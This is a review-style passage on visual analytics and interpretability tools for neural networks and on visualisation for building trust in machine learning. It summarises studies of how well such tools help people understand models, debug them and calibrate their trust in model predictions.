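Beginners are unlikely to notice mistakes in explanations written by a model, so ELIA checks each claim against the data behind the display. For one attribution method, 9 of 68 claims failed this check. ELIA shows learners which claims failed, but the model that wrote the explanations also checks some of the less precise claims and could miss its own errors.

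### What carries over to everyday chatbots

Non-experts can learn from these tools that a language model produces one token at a time and that settings such as temperature affect which token it chooses. With some guidance, they can also run a simple experiment on a model's activations. They have more difficulty judging what the result means, because testing a claim about a model usually requires many prompts and some knowledge of what each method leaves out.

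It is less clear whether this helps them understand the chatbots they use. PatchLens participants scored lowest on questions about examples in a prompt, the difference between a confident answer and a correct one, and whether a model looks up its answers or generates them. In one question, a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. That figure is generated text like the rest of the sentence and doesn't measure how reliable the answer is. Someone can watch a model select each token and still misunderstand this. PatchLens participants rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5, slightly above the other group's 3.30, but answered fewer questions correctly.

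A chatbot also differs from the model in a teaching tool because it may receive hidden instructions, search the web or add notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. A learner who has studied only the model could wrongly attribute the effects of these additions to the model's weights.

Better knowledge might not change people's behaviour. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting studies of short courses on language models. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that an explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers and rewording their questions. The experiments with Transformer Explainer, PatchLens and ELIA did not measure how participants used chatbots afterwards.

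## Evidence that the tools are used and improve models

Researchers have run randomised experiments comparing teaching tools with blog posts, videos and other teaching tools. Most of the evidence for tools meant to help people improve a network comes from the papers that introduce them. In a typical paper, the designers and a few experts try the tool on one or two models and describe what they found.

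### What 52 papers report

Subramonyam and Hullman examined how well such papers support their claims. They started with the 259 papers in Yuan and colleagues' survey and added 155 from 2020 to 2022, for a total of 414. They kept papers that presented an interactive display, explained how a person could use it to change a model or its data, stated design goals, and included some kind of evaluation. Only 76 papers met these criteria. Subramonyam and Hullman sampled 52 of them and spent two to three hours on each. The sample includes CNNVis, DeepEyes, LSTMVis and RetainVis, but also some tools for models that are not neural networks, such as decision trees.

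These criteria favour papers that report results, so evidence of benefits is probably more common in this sample than in the field as a whole.

Researchers consulted experts about what a tool should do in 40 papers (76.9%). They consulted machine learning experts in 26 papers (50%) and domain experts in five (9.6%). Only five papers included both kinds of expert, although many of the tools require knowledge of both models and a field such as medicine. Subramonyam and Hullman also found that authors often didn't explain how they had chosen their experts or what the experts knew.

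The most common role for people was to interpret or assess a model, in 25 papers (48.1%), followed by finding and fixing errors, in 15 (28.8%). Only two papers gave people a role in preparing data, and three in monitoring training. Many authors therefore promised understanding more than repairs, but most of them described some action that could follow from it:

| What happened after someone learned something from the tool | Papers |
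|---|---|
| An expert acted on it | 15 |
| Only the authors acted on it, in their own case studies | 12 |
| An expert or the authors suggested an action | 15 |
| Nobody took or suggested an action | 10 |

Nineteen papers describe or measure the effect of an action, usually as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 (63%) give no concrete evidence that the tool affected the modelling work. In eight of those 33, someone changed a model or its data, but the paper doesn't report what difference this made.

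Researchers collected users' comments or ratings in 34 papers, but measured how well people performed with the tool in only eight. The designers of DataDebugger, for example, used logs from an expert's session to track how the accuracy of the labels changed after each round of corrections. This is better evidence than a favourable comment, because an expert can enjoy using a tool and still make the labels worse.

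### A few experts and familiar data

Subramonyam and Hullman argue that many claims about these tools are fitted too closely to the test cases, a problem they compare to overfitting. Authors usually present one to three cases in which their tool seems to help. This shows that the tool can help someone, but not that it improves models on average.

Designers can honestly report that a tool improved a model even if the tool has no benefit on average. Suppose that changes made with the tool improve a model half the time and make it worse half the time. If its designers try it on three models, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Readers who see only that improvement cannot know how often the tool fails.

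Authors rarely report how long the designers searched for a good example. If a finding took ten minutes, other users might make similar ones, but if it took three months of trying different models, it may be hard to repeat. Subramonyam and Hullman mention the LSTMVis team as an exception, because its members wrote that they had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

The choice of experts can also make a tool look better. In several papers, the same people advised on the design and then evaluated the result. They had asked for certain displays and had months to learn to read them, so they were likely to find the tool useful. A developer who downloads the tool has neither advantage. One paper describes a hypothetical domain expert who knows little about complex modelling but uses a tool that requires her to interpret a model's weights and residuals (the differences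 between its predictions and the true values).

The data are often familiar as well, drawn from collections that researchers have studied for years. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). If a new display shows that a network confuses sevens with ones, this is a useful check that the display works, but researchers already knew that these digits look alike. The CNNVis team found MNIST too simple to reveal much about diagnosing or refining a network.

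An expert's explanation for an error is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the network or collecting new data, but few authors mention this.

### What design studies are for

Many of these papers can be defended against much of this criticism because they are design studies, in which researchers work closely with a few people on a real problem, build a tool for them, and draw lessons for other designers. Designers can learn from such a study without a controlled trial that measures the tool's average effect. For this purpose, six experts who meet the team every two weeks may be more useful than 60 who try the tool for an hour.

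Subramonyam and Hullman largely accept this, and think it may be too early to expect results in this field to hold generally or to be repeatable by others. They object when authors carry out a design study but then conclude that involving people improves machine learning. Later authors cite these conclusions as established, for example by writing that visual analytics "has achieved great success" in interpreting networks.

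They recommend that authors report more about each study, including how long users need to learn the tool, where users got confused or failed, how much work it took to find the examples, and how well the model performed before and after any change. These recommendations seem sensible and should take fairly little extra work, since the designers already have most of this information. The added detail would help a developer judge whether her own situation is similar, though it wouldn't turn a case study into a controlled comparison.

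### Data scientists who misread their charts

A tool can also fail because its users misunderstand what they see. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models. Neither tool was specific to deep learning, and the study did not include a neural network. The first tool builds a model that makes predictions by adding up the values of separate curves, one for each input, which users can plot. The second, SHAP, is a feature attribution method, which the team applied to a model made of many decision trees.

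The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then planted six such problems in a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven other data scientists each used one of the two tools in a notebook to explore the data and the model, and answered questions about both. The researchers counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it or said it needed more testing.

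| Planted problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data are old and may no longer apply | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages have been replaced by the average age | 4 |
| Two columns both record education | 3 |
| Working hours are divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

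On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In the example of the missing ages, two participants explained away a problem that the charts showed clearly. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a conspicuous peak at that age. One participant noticed the peak and didn't know the reason for it, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another ran a statistical test, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded that there was no problem. But the test used the same faulty data, so the match was not evidence that the data were correct.

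Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. Two others made little use of their tool, one because he or she could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw the same kinds of chart but couldn't explore the data. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in the charts that explain a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so in each of the two other kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. The test was strict, because repeating the axis title didn't count as an accurate description. Someone may also be able to compare two bars correctly without being able to define their units.

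For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to use it. Overall, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds considered it more or less ready. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

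It is unclear how far these results apply to visual analytics for neural networks. A table of ages and occupations is easier to understand than the activations of a hidden layer, so people might make even more mistakes with networks. But the people who look at activations may be specialists who know their displays well. The study makes it risky to rely on an expert's remark that a tool was helpful, because its participants felt confident and missed more than half of the problems.

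### Ready-made explanations and people's own code

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, comparing practitioners with and without such tools. They divided 119 people into five groups and asked everyone the same five multiple-choice questions about the income data and a model, such as which age range is most likely to have a high income.

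The control group got a trained model without ready-made explanations, so its members had to write or adapt code to get charts. Two groups got static charts from the same two methods as in the earlier study. The last two groups got interactive tools: Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, in which users can edit a person's data and see how the prediction changes. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and expected the interactive tools to make people think more carefully.

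| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Static charts of an additive model | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Static charts from SHAP | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

All four groups with tools did significantly worse than the control group. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average, only slightly below what these groups achieved. Many participants chose a wrong answer that looked right at first sight on the chart, rather than simply guessing. Kaur and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The interactive tools did not prevent it, and they took more mental effort than the static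 charts without leading to better answers.

There are several reasons not to conclude that people should avoid these tools:

- The researchers wrote some of the wrong options to match a hasty reading of the charts. This is a fair way to test for satisficing, but ordinary questions might have produced a smaller difference.
- The control group was not entirely without help. Its members had links, sample code and optional hints, one of which contained an explanation chart that the other groups saw from the start. They opened about three hints each, twice as many as the groups with static charts.
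- The control group's model came from different software, although the researchers report that its outputs matched those of one of the other models.
- Nobody had to improve a model or live with the consequences of a wrong answer, and the experiment included no neural networks.

The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that people learn more about a model when they have to work for the explanation. The control group spent at least four times as long on the questions, which may explain much of its advantage. A developer with a deadline to fix a network may take more care with a chart than a volunteer who receives a $25 gift card. Still, the results count against the common assumption in visual analytics that people will examine a model more thoroughly if they can interact with it.

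### The displays people make in ordinary work

Many practitioners normally work much like the control group, in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which they run code in small steps and see the output below each one. For *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2024) collected 297,800 notebooks to find out how the people who wrote them check their work. About 50,000 came from GitHub and the rest from Kaggle, a site known for machine learning competitions.

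About 60% of the notebooks contained code that prints a result, most often a measure of model performance. About 40% had steps that end by displaying output such as a table or chart. The most common charts included bar charts, plots of counts for each category, heatmaps and box plots. Only 8.5% of the notebooks contained an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false.

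Shome and colleagues then examined 71 of the printed or displayed outputs. In 33 cases the author was checking a model's performance, in seven the distribution of the data, and in four the progress of training. One author drew a confusion matrix as a heatmap. Another wrote a short function to show random images with the classifier's predictions, to judge them by eye.

Practitioners therefore use displays for some of the tasks that visual analytics tools support, and in both cases they mostly look at how a trained model performs. But a simple chart takes one line of code and appears where the person is already working. A developer has a reason to learn a separate tool only if it shows something she can't easily plot herself, such as which neurons respond to a group of misclassified photographs.

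Shome and colleagues did not count visual analytics tools, so their figures can't show how many of the people who wrote the notebooks also use TensorBoard or a similar tool. About 83% of the notebooks came from Kaggle, where competitors usually receive a finished data set and a fixed measure of success. Engineers who maintain a product probably spend more time on data quality and comparing versions. The collection also covers machine learning in general, not only neural networks.

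Checking data by eye works only while someone is looking, and visual analytics tools share this weakness. A programmer may print the type of every column, see that all are numbers, and move on. If next month's data contain text, the code prints the new types and continues. Shome and colleagues suggest turning such checks into assertions. One notebook they found did this for a more serious problem, stopping the program if any pet in the training data also appeared in the test data.

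This suggests a sensible way to combine displays with automatic checks. A developer needs a display to discover a problem she hadn't thought of, such as a network that fails on night photographs. She can then write a check that stops the release of any version with less than, say, 80% accuracy at night. Nobody has to look at the display again to catch that problem, so a tool can be valuable even if a developer opens it only a few times a year.

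### What usage figures can show

Usage figures are an imperfect measure of a tool's value, since a useful tool may be opened only rarely. They would still help distinguish tools that people adopt from prototypes that nobody uses after publication. Subramonyam and Hullman found such figures in only a few of the 52 papers, mostly page views or similar statistics from public releases.

The published figures for LSTMVis, Neuronpedia and Transformer Explainer show considerable public interest, but not how many people use the tools regularly or whether anyone's model improved.

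The most informative figure would be the share of new users who return a month later to work on a different model. A company that runs a tool on its own platform, as Facebook did with ActiVis, could calculate this from its logs. Maintenance is a weaker sign of use, since a team may keep updating a tool that few people need. But a tool that no longer runs with current software is unlikely to have many users, even if its original evaluation was good.

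### The claim of unequivocal evidence

Three years after Subramonyam and Hullman's criticism, Xing and colleagues wrote that their survey of 184 papers provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. They base this much more favourable conclusion on the actions that the papers report and on an argument from information theory.

Xing and colleagues compare how much information people get from different views of a model with the effort required to get it. In the bird example, the network's accuracy takes a second to read but doesn't reveal the crow errors, while looking through all the test photographs would take days. The confusion matrix takes little longer to read than the accuracy and makes the crow errors easy to see. They conclude that displays together with statistics offer a better balance of information and effort than statistics alone.

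This is a plausible account of how a display can help, but it doesn't show that people with a display make better decisions. Xing and colleagues did not measure both effort and results, which would be needed to show that. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the groups with tools got about two questions right in roughly four minutes, while the control group got three right in almost 20 minutes. The groups with tools got far more correct answers per minute, but that measure can mislead because immediate guessing would score even higher.

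The reported actions are stronger evidence, but they support a more modest claim. Users acted within the tool in 60.3% of the papers, and Xing and colleagues estimate that the share has risen to about 65% or more since 2022. This shows at least that researchers have built tools that let people change labels, features, settings and architectures. Some individual cases are also persuasive. The researcher who used CNNVis had already given up on his network, so the tool quite likely helped him find the fault.

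But published papers can't show how often the tools fail, because designers have little reason to write about a tool that didn't help, and they choose which cases to present. A larger survey doesn't correct this. If all 184 tools were like the imaginary one with no average benefit, and each team tried its tool on three models, about 161 teams would still have at least one improvement to report. So a high count of successes doesn't distinguish useful tools from useless ones that are selectively reported.

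Xing and colleagues also excluded empirical studies that did not involve a concrete visual analytics system. This makes sense for a survey of how tools work, but it removes one kind of paper that might report unfavourable results. They acknowledge that if a tool only explains a model, its users may act on the explanation hours or days later, and it is unclear how researchers should measure the benefit.

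The evidence supports the claim that visual analytics can help people improve models, but it does not establish how often or by how much.

### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether a tool helps users improve models, researchers would have to compare similar users working on the same models with and without it. For example, they could recruit developers who train image classifiers and give each of them two networks with hidden faults. Each developer would examine one network with her usual software plus the tool, and the other with her usual software alone. If she normally asks an AI agent for help, she should have it both times, so that the comparison shows what the tool adds to the software she already uses.

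The researchers would randomly assign half of the developers to use the tool on the first network and the other half to use it on the second. They would also vary the order, since people may get better with practice. Every developer would get a few hours to learn the tool, then the same amount of time and computing power for each network.

The networks should have different kinds of faults, such as wrong labels, neurons that never activate and too few night photographs. A few should have no serious faults, because participants in the 2020 study tended to find an explanation for whatever they saw. These networks would show whether a display leads developers to repair things that aren't broken.

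The main result would be each repaired network's accuracy on test images that neither the developers nor the tool's designers had seen. Because training involves chance, the researchers should retrain each version several times and average the results. They should also record whether the developer identified the right cause, how long she took and how many training runs she needed, because a tool that saves three weeks of training would be useful even if accuracy stayed the same.

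The number of developers depends on how much the benefit varies from person to person. For an 80% chance of detecting a real average gain at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is

n = 7.84 × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest average gain worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the individual gains. If s is 4 percentage points and d is 2, the experiment needs about 32 developers. If d is 1, it needs about 126. With six experts, as in the CNNVis study, researchers could reliably detect only average gains of roughly 5 points or more.

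One such experiment would answer the question for one tool and one range of faults. Studies of other users would need different measures of success, such as how many correct decisions doctors make about patients, or whether interpretability researchers' claims about a model hold up on new prompts.

A large company could run a longer version in ordinary work by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams and comparing their models with those of the other teams after six months. The comparison should include teams that received the tool but ignored it, because leaving them out would favour the tool. The company would also learn how many teams still used the tool after the first few weeks.

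## Comparison with visualisation for building trust

A visual tool can affect people's decisions without improving a model, by changing how much they rely on the model's answers. Some visualisation researchers work directly on getting doctors, analysts and others to trust machine learning models, and they often assume that people will trust a model once they understand it. Surveys of this work report a very different audience from that of deep learning tools, though much of the difference comes from how the surveyors defined and counted users.

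### What the trust surveys collected

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, collected 200 papers, nearly all published between January 2008 and January 2020. They searched for pairs of words, one about machine learning and one about trust. The 21 trust words include "accuracy", "error", "explore" and "interact", so the search could find papers that never mention trust. They then removed papers they considered unrelated. One of them classified three quarters of the remaining papers, which makes the labels more consistent, but most of the results therefore depend on one person's judgement.

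*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024) extended the collection to 542 techniques by September 2023, using the same 119 categories. Anyone can browse this extended collection online as TrustMLVis.

Surveys of visualisation for building trust and surveys of visualisation for deep learning describe many of the same tools from different points of view. The 2020 trust collection, for example, includes ActiVis, CNNVis, LSTMVis and the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, although their designers mainly wanted to help people inspect networks.

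Both trust surveys take their definition from Lee and See's 2004 article on automation, which describes trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The ranger whose network identifies animals at night, for example, is uncertain because she can't check every photograph, and vulnerable because she may make a bad decision if the network is wrong. Her trust is different from her reliance, which is whether she acts on the network's answers, and from the network's trustworthiness, which depends partly on how often those answers are right.

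Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably in the 2020 survey. This helps explain why a tool for correcting labels can count as a tool for building trust. Correct labels make a model more trustworthy, but a doctor who uses the model has no reason to trust it more if she never hears about the corrections.

### Five levels of trust

The surveys divide trust into five levels, which follow the order of the work on a model. Problems at an early level can affect all the later ones. If a concern is relevant to several levels, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues assign it to the lowest. They also distinguish a learning method, such as decision trees, from a concrete model produced by training with particular data and settings.

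| Level | What someone may want to check | Example from the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Whether the sources are reliable | AnchorViz arranges data around reference points chosen by the user, to reveal discrepancies between related items |
| Processed data | Whether the prepared data contain bias or outliers | FairVis lets users compare how fairly a model treats different subgroups |
| Learning method | How the method works and why training fails | DeepTracker helps users find unusual patterns in the training logs of convolutional networks |
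| Concrete model | How well this model works and where it errs | A framework by Mühlbacher and Piringer shows where a model's predictions are systematically too high or too low |
| Evaluation and user expectations | Whether the results convince the people who have to use them | Squares displays performance measures together with the individual examples behind them |

The first level covers problems that no display of a network's activations would reveal. A researcher told the survey team about a study in which people with Parkinson's disease wore sensors on their wrists. The research team couldn't see what the patients were doing, so its model counted activities such as cutting grass as tremor. Tools for this level are rare. By 2023, 8% of the techniques dealt with the reliability of sources and 4% with how people had collected the data.

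The levels are based partly on a questionnaire with 27 participants, nearly all of them educated in computer science or a related field. They rated 15 possible uses of visualisation, and most scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. The only statement they clearly rejected was that one well-designed performance measure would be enough to judge a model. Five participants wanted to see everything, from the raw data to the results. One warned that people who steer a model's training by eye might "fish" for the results they want.

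These answers show what people with experience of machine learning would like to see, but not whether seeing it would change anyone's trust. They are even weaker evidence about doctors or members of the public, who know much less about how models work.

### The 2023 figures

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues recorded every group that a technique is for, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Intended users | Techniques (of 542) | Share |
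|---|---|---|
| Practitioners and domain experts | 424 | 78% |
| Machine learning experts | 204 | 38% |
| Developers | 113 | 21% |
| Beginners | 104 | 19% |

The surveys classify tasks using Liu and colleagues' scheme of understanding, diagnosis and refinement, and add comparison. Understanding is the most common, with 58% of the techniques, followed by steering (30%), debugging (24%) and comparing learning methods (21%). Since 2020, the share for understanding has risen by about ten percentage points, and the share for comparing has fallen by about the same amount. The surveys of deep learning tools also found that understanding is the main task, so the tasks differ less than the users seem to.

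Two other categories are even more common than understanding. Of the 542 techniques, 62% display a model's performance, and 76% use performance measures or results to show that a model meets expectations. So the most common way to support trust is to show that a model works well, although Chatzimparmpas and colleagues don't consider performance measures sufficient on their own.

User evaluation has become more common. In 2020, 51% of the techniques (102 of 200) had not been evaluated by users, but by 2023 the share had fallen to 36% (196 of 542). If the older labels are unchanged, only 27% of the added techniques (94 of 342) lack a user evaluation.

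But an evaluation can be as little as comments from an expert during development. Only 24% of the techniques had a standard user study, in which people solve tasks while researchers measure things like speed and accuracy, and 5% were compared with another tool. The survey has no category for whether anyone measured trust, so it can't show how many of these 542 techniques for enhancing trust actually do so.

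### Who debugs

The 2023 survey also reports correlations between user groups and tasks. Debugging has a correlation of +0.24 with developers and −0.22 with practitioners and domain experts. Both are weak, since correlations range from −1 to +1.

For yes-or-no labels like these, the correlation is

r = (n × a − b × c) / √(b × c × (n − b) × (n − c))

Of the n techniques, b are for a given group of users, c are for a given task, and a are for both. With n = 542, b = 113 for developers and c = 129 for debugging, a correlation of 0.24 means that a is 49. The same calculation for practitioners and domain experts gives a = 80.

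| Whom the technique is for | Techniques | For debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, perhaps among others | 113 | 49 (43%) |
| Only other groups | 429 | 80 (19%) |
| Practitioners and domain experts, perhaps among others | 424 | 80 (19%) |
| Only other groups | 118 | 49 (42%) |

A technique for developers is more than twice as likely to support debugging as one that isn't. But because practitioners and domain experts are such a large group, 80 of the 129 debugging techniques (62%) are for them, though some may also be for others. The negative correlation therefore doesn't justify treating debugging as a task only for developers. We also can't tell from it whether these 80 techniques are for engineers, who could retrain a model, or for doctors, who usually couldn't.

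### How much of the contrast comes from definitions

La Rosa and colleagues assigned 85% of their 67 deep learning tools to architects or trainers and 15% to end users. By comparison, 78% of trust tools were for practitioners and domain experts. This suggests that deep learning tools are mostly for people who build or train models, while trust tools are mostly for people who apply models in their own field.

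However, the 15% and the 78% describe different groups. La Rosa and colleagues classify an engineer who trains a known network on new data as a trainer, while the trust surveys put her in the same category as a doctor. Merging trainers and end users in the deep learning survey gives 60% (40 of 67), which reduces the gap from 63 percentage points to 18. The difference in definition therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the gap.

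La Rosa and colleagues also gave each tool only one user label, for the least expert group that could use it, whereas Chatzimparmpas and colleagues gave the 542 techniques 845 labels, or about 1.6 each. The 78% therefore includes many techniques that are also for machine learning experts or developers. Between 204 and 317 techniques (38% to 58%) are for at least one of these two groups, depending on how much they overlap.

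The result of applying the single-label rule to the trust collection depends on how one groups the 104 techniques for beginners. If beginners form a separate group and all their techniques are also for practitioners, the practitioners' share falls to 320 of 542, or 59%, almost the same as in the deep learning survey. But La Rosa and colleagues' end users include people who know nothing about deep learning, so one could also merge beginners with practitioners and domain experts. The share would then be between 78% and 97%.

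The trust surveys also cover all of machine learning, including decision trees and methods for grouping similar data. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues put the share for deep learning at 64%, but they get this by adding the counts for ten network types (345) and dividing by 542. A technique that works with two types is counted twice, so the true share is probably lower.

This wider scope may explain much of the remaining gap. Techniques for images usually involve neural networks, and they are less often for practitioners and domain experts (correlation −0.25). By the formula above, about 114 of the 180 image techniques (63%) are for this group, compared with about 310 of the other 362 (86%). The 63% is close to the 60% for deep learning tools.

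There may still be a real difference. Developers can often test a model themselves, whereas domain experts have to decide whether to accept a finished one, so researchers interested in trust have good reason to design for them. But the published totals are consistent with any difference from zero to nearly 40 points. The individual labels are available online, and counting only the deep learning techniques, once each, would narrow this range, though the two teams would still have judged different papers by different rules.

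Both counts are also getting old. Xing and colleagues found that end users have become a more common audience, which suggests that the audience for deep learning tools may have become more like that of the trust surveys since 2023.

### Explanations can raise trust without more understanding

To help people make better decisions by understanding a model, a display has to improve their understanding, and that understanding has to change their trust in the right direction. If a model is unreliable, people who understand it well should trust it less.

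*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment on Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings in few trials. People rated their trust in a system with and without an explanation, given as visuals, rules or ordinary text. All three formats raised the total trust score. With visual explanations, the average rose from 60.2 to 62.8, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But participants did not consistently rate the system as more understandable or predictable with an explanation.

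The result suggests that an explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. It cites an experiment in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If this is common, user satisfaction is poor evidence that a display helps people judge a model. Similarly, the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' studies were confident despite misreading their charts.

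Medical experiments show a similar gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 72.5% of its studies used heatmaps or similar displays of feature attribution. In one study with 97 participants, people rated such heatmaps as easy to understand and reported high trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons made diagnoses with and without help:

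| Help | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| The AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction helped, but the heatmap added less than one percentage point, which the review counts as no additional benefit. Surgeons were wrong in 31% of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, so the heatmap did not reliably show when the prediction deserved trust.

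### An experiment that measured calibration

Trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable a model is. The ranger's network is right for 92.4% of all photographs but only 60% of those taken at night. If she expects it to be right 92.4% of the time, her trust is correct on average, but she trusts it slightly too little by day and far too much at night. Researchers who want to know whether she can spot unreliable answers have to compare her trust with the network's performance for each case, or at least for each kind of case.

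*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared how much 418 adults in the UK trusted a network that detects skin cancer with how well the network performed. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with the network's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well the image matched the training data, and a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. After each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated the accuracy best could earn a bonus.

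One group saw no examples of predictions beforehand. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction considerably, even though the lesion was the same.

Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and not on every measure. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the network's performance. The group that received the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. The researchers consider their hypothesis that exposing limitations calibrates trust best only partly confirmed.

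Participants also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, possibly because nobody told them which predictions were wrong. Someone using such an app at home often wouldn't find out either.

Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the network did better on some sets than on others. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the network's performance, while the information people received beforehand explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the 31% partly follows from measuring trust against performance. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, their trust would be 10 points too high for a set on which the network was 60% accurate, and 10 points too low for one on which it was 80% accurate. The set would then explain all the variation, even if nobody had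 noticed how good the predictions were.

A better test is whether people rated the predictions differently depending on the set, which explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. People probably noticed some of the difference in quality, but not much. They also hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, since the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93.

Average trust was 70 out of 100 and did not differ significantly from the network's accuracy on the cases people had seen. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence. Since every group saw the heatmaps, we can't tell from this experiment whether heatmaps improved or harmed how well people calibrated their trust. People still found it hard to adjust their trust, even with a heatmap and two scores for every image.

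### Following advice and judging it

Two recent experiments without visual explanations show more clearly how extra information can make people follow AI advice without helping them judge it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the model's answers had a supporting citation. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no citation and 35% of the time if it had one.

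Physicians accepted correct advice 43 points more often when it came with a citation, and wrong advice 57 points more often. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of this. Still, physicians weren't using the citations to separate good answers from bad ones. A plausible-looking heatmap could have the same effect, because it also makes an answer look well supported.

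*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured success by how often people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The advice was right 75% of the time. People succeeded in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone, 63.1% when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input, 63.9% when they saw written explanations instead of the separate advice, and 66.9% when they saw both.

People in the richer conditions scored higher mainly because they followed the advice more often. They did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Across all conditions, participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same increase in following its advice would have lowered scores.

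Studies of displays should report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because a single average can hide the difference, especially if the model is usually right.

### When more trust is useful

Raising trust can still be useful, because people who reject a good model also make avoidable errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested supporting explanations that appeared only when a person's trust in the AI was low. In those cases, the explanations reduced unjustified rejection of the AI's advice by 13% to 31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, compared with no intervention. In one task, always showing explanations made people with low trust reject good advice more often, perhaps because they had seen too many misleading explanations.

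Some evidence from medicine is also favourable. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of these deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, and clinicians were better at judging them when given explanations. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. The effect of an explanation seems to depend on what it contains, how much people already trust the model and whether they have time to think.

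Heatmaps often lack the information that people need to calibrate their trust. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated heatmaps as the least effective explanation overall. One pointed out that a heatmap shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. Surgeons also found that the heatmaps emphasised obvious structures more than the areas next to them, where a mistake is most dangerous. This is a problem for existing tools because all ten end-user tools in La Rosa and colleagues' survey rely on feature attribution.

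### Raising trust and calibrating it

The 2020 trust survey mentions "appropriate" trust when it describes a US research programme, but its title and most of its text are about enhancing trust. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that getting people to trust automated decisions about them is probably the easiest way to reduce their objections. This may be true for the company that makes the decisions, but someone refused a loan by a faulty model has good reason to object, and a display that persuades her not to would leave her worse off. Lee and See, whose definition of trust the survey adopts, aimed for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible.

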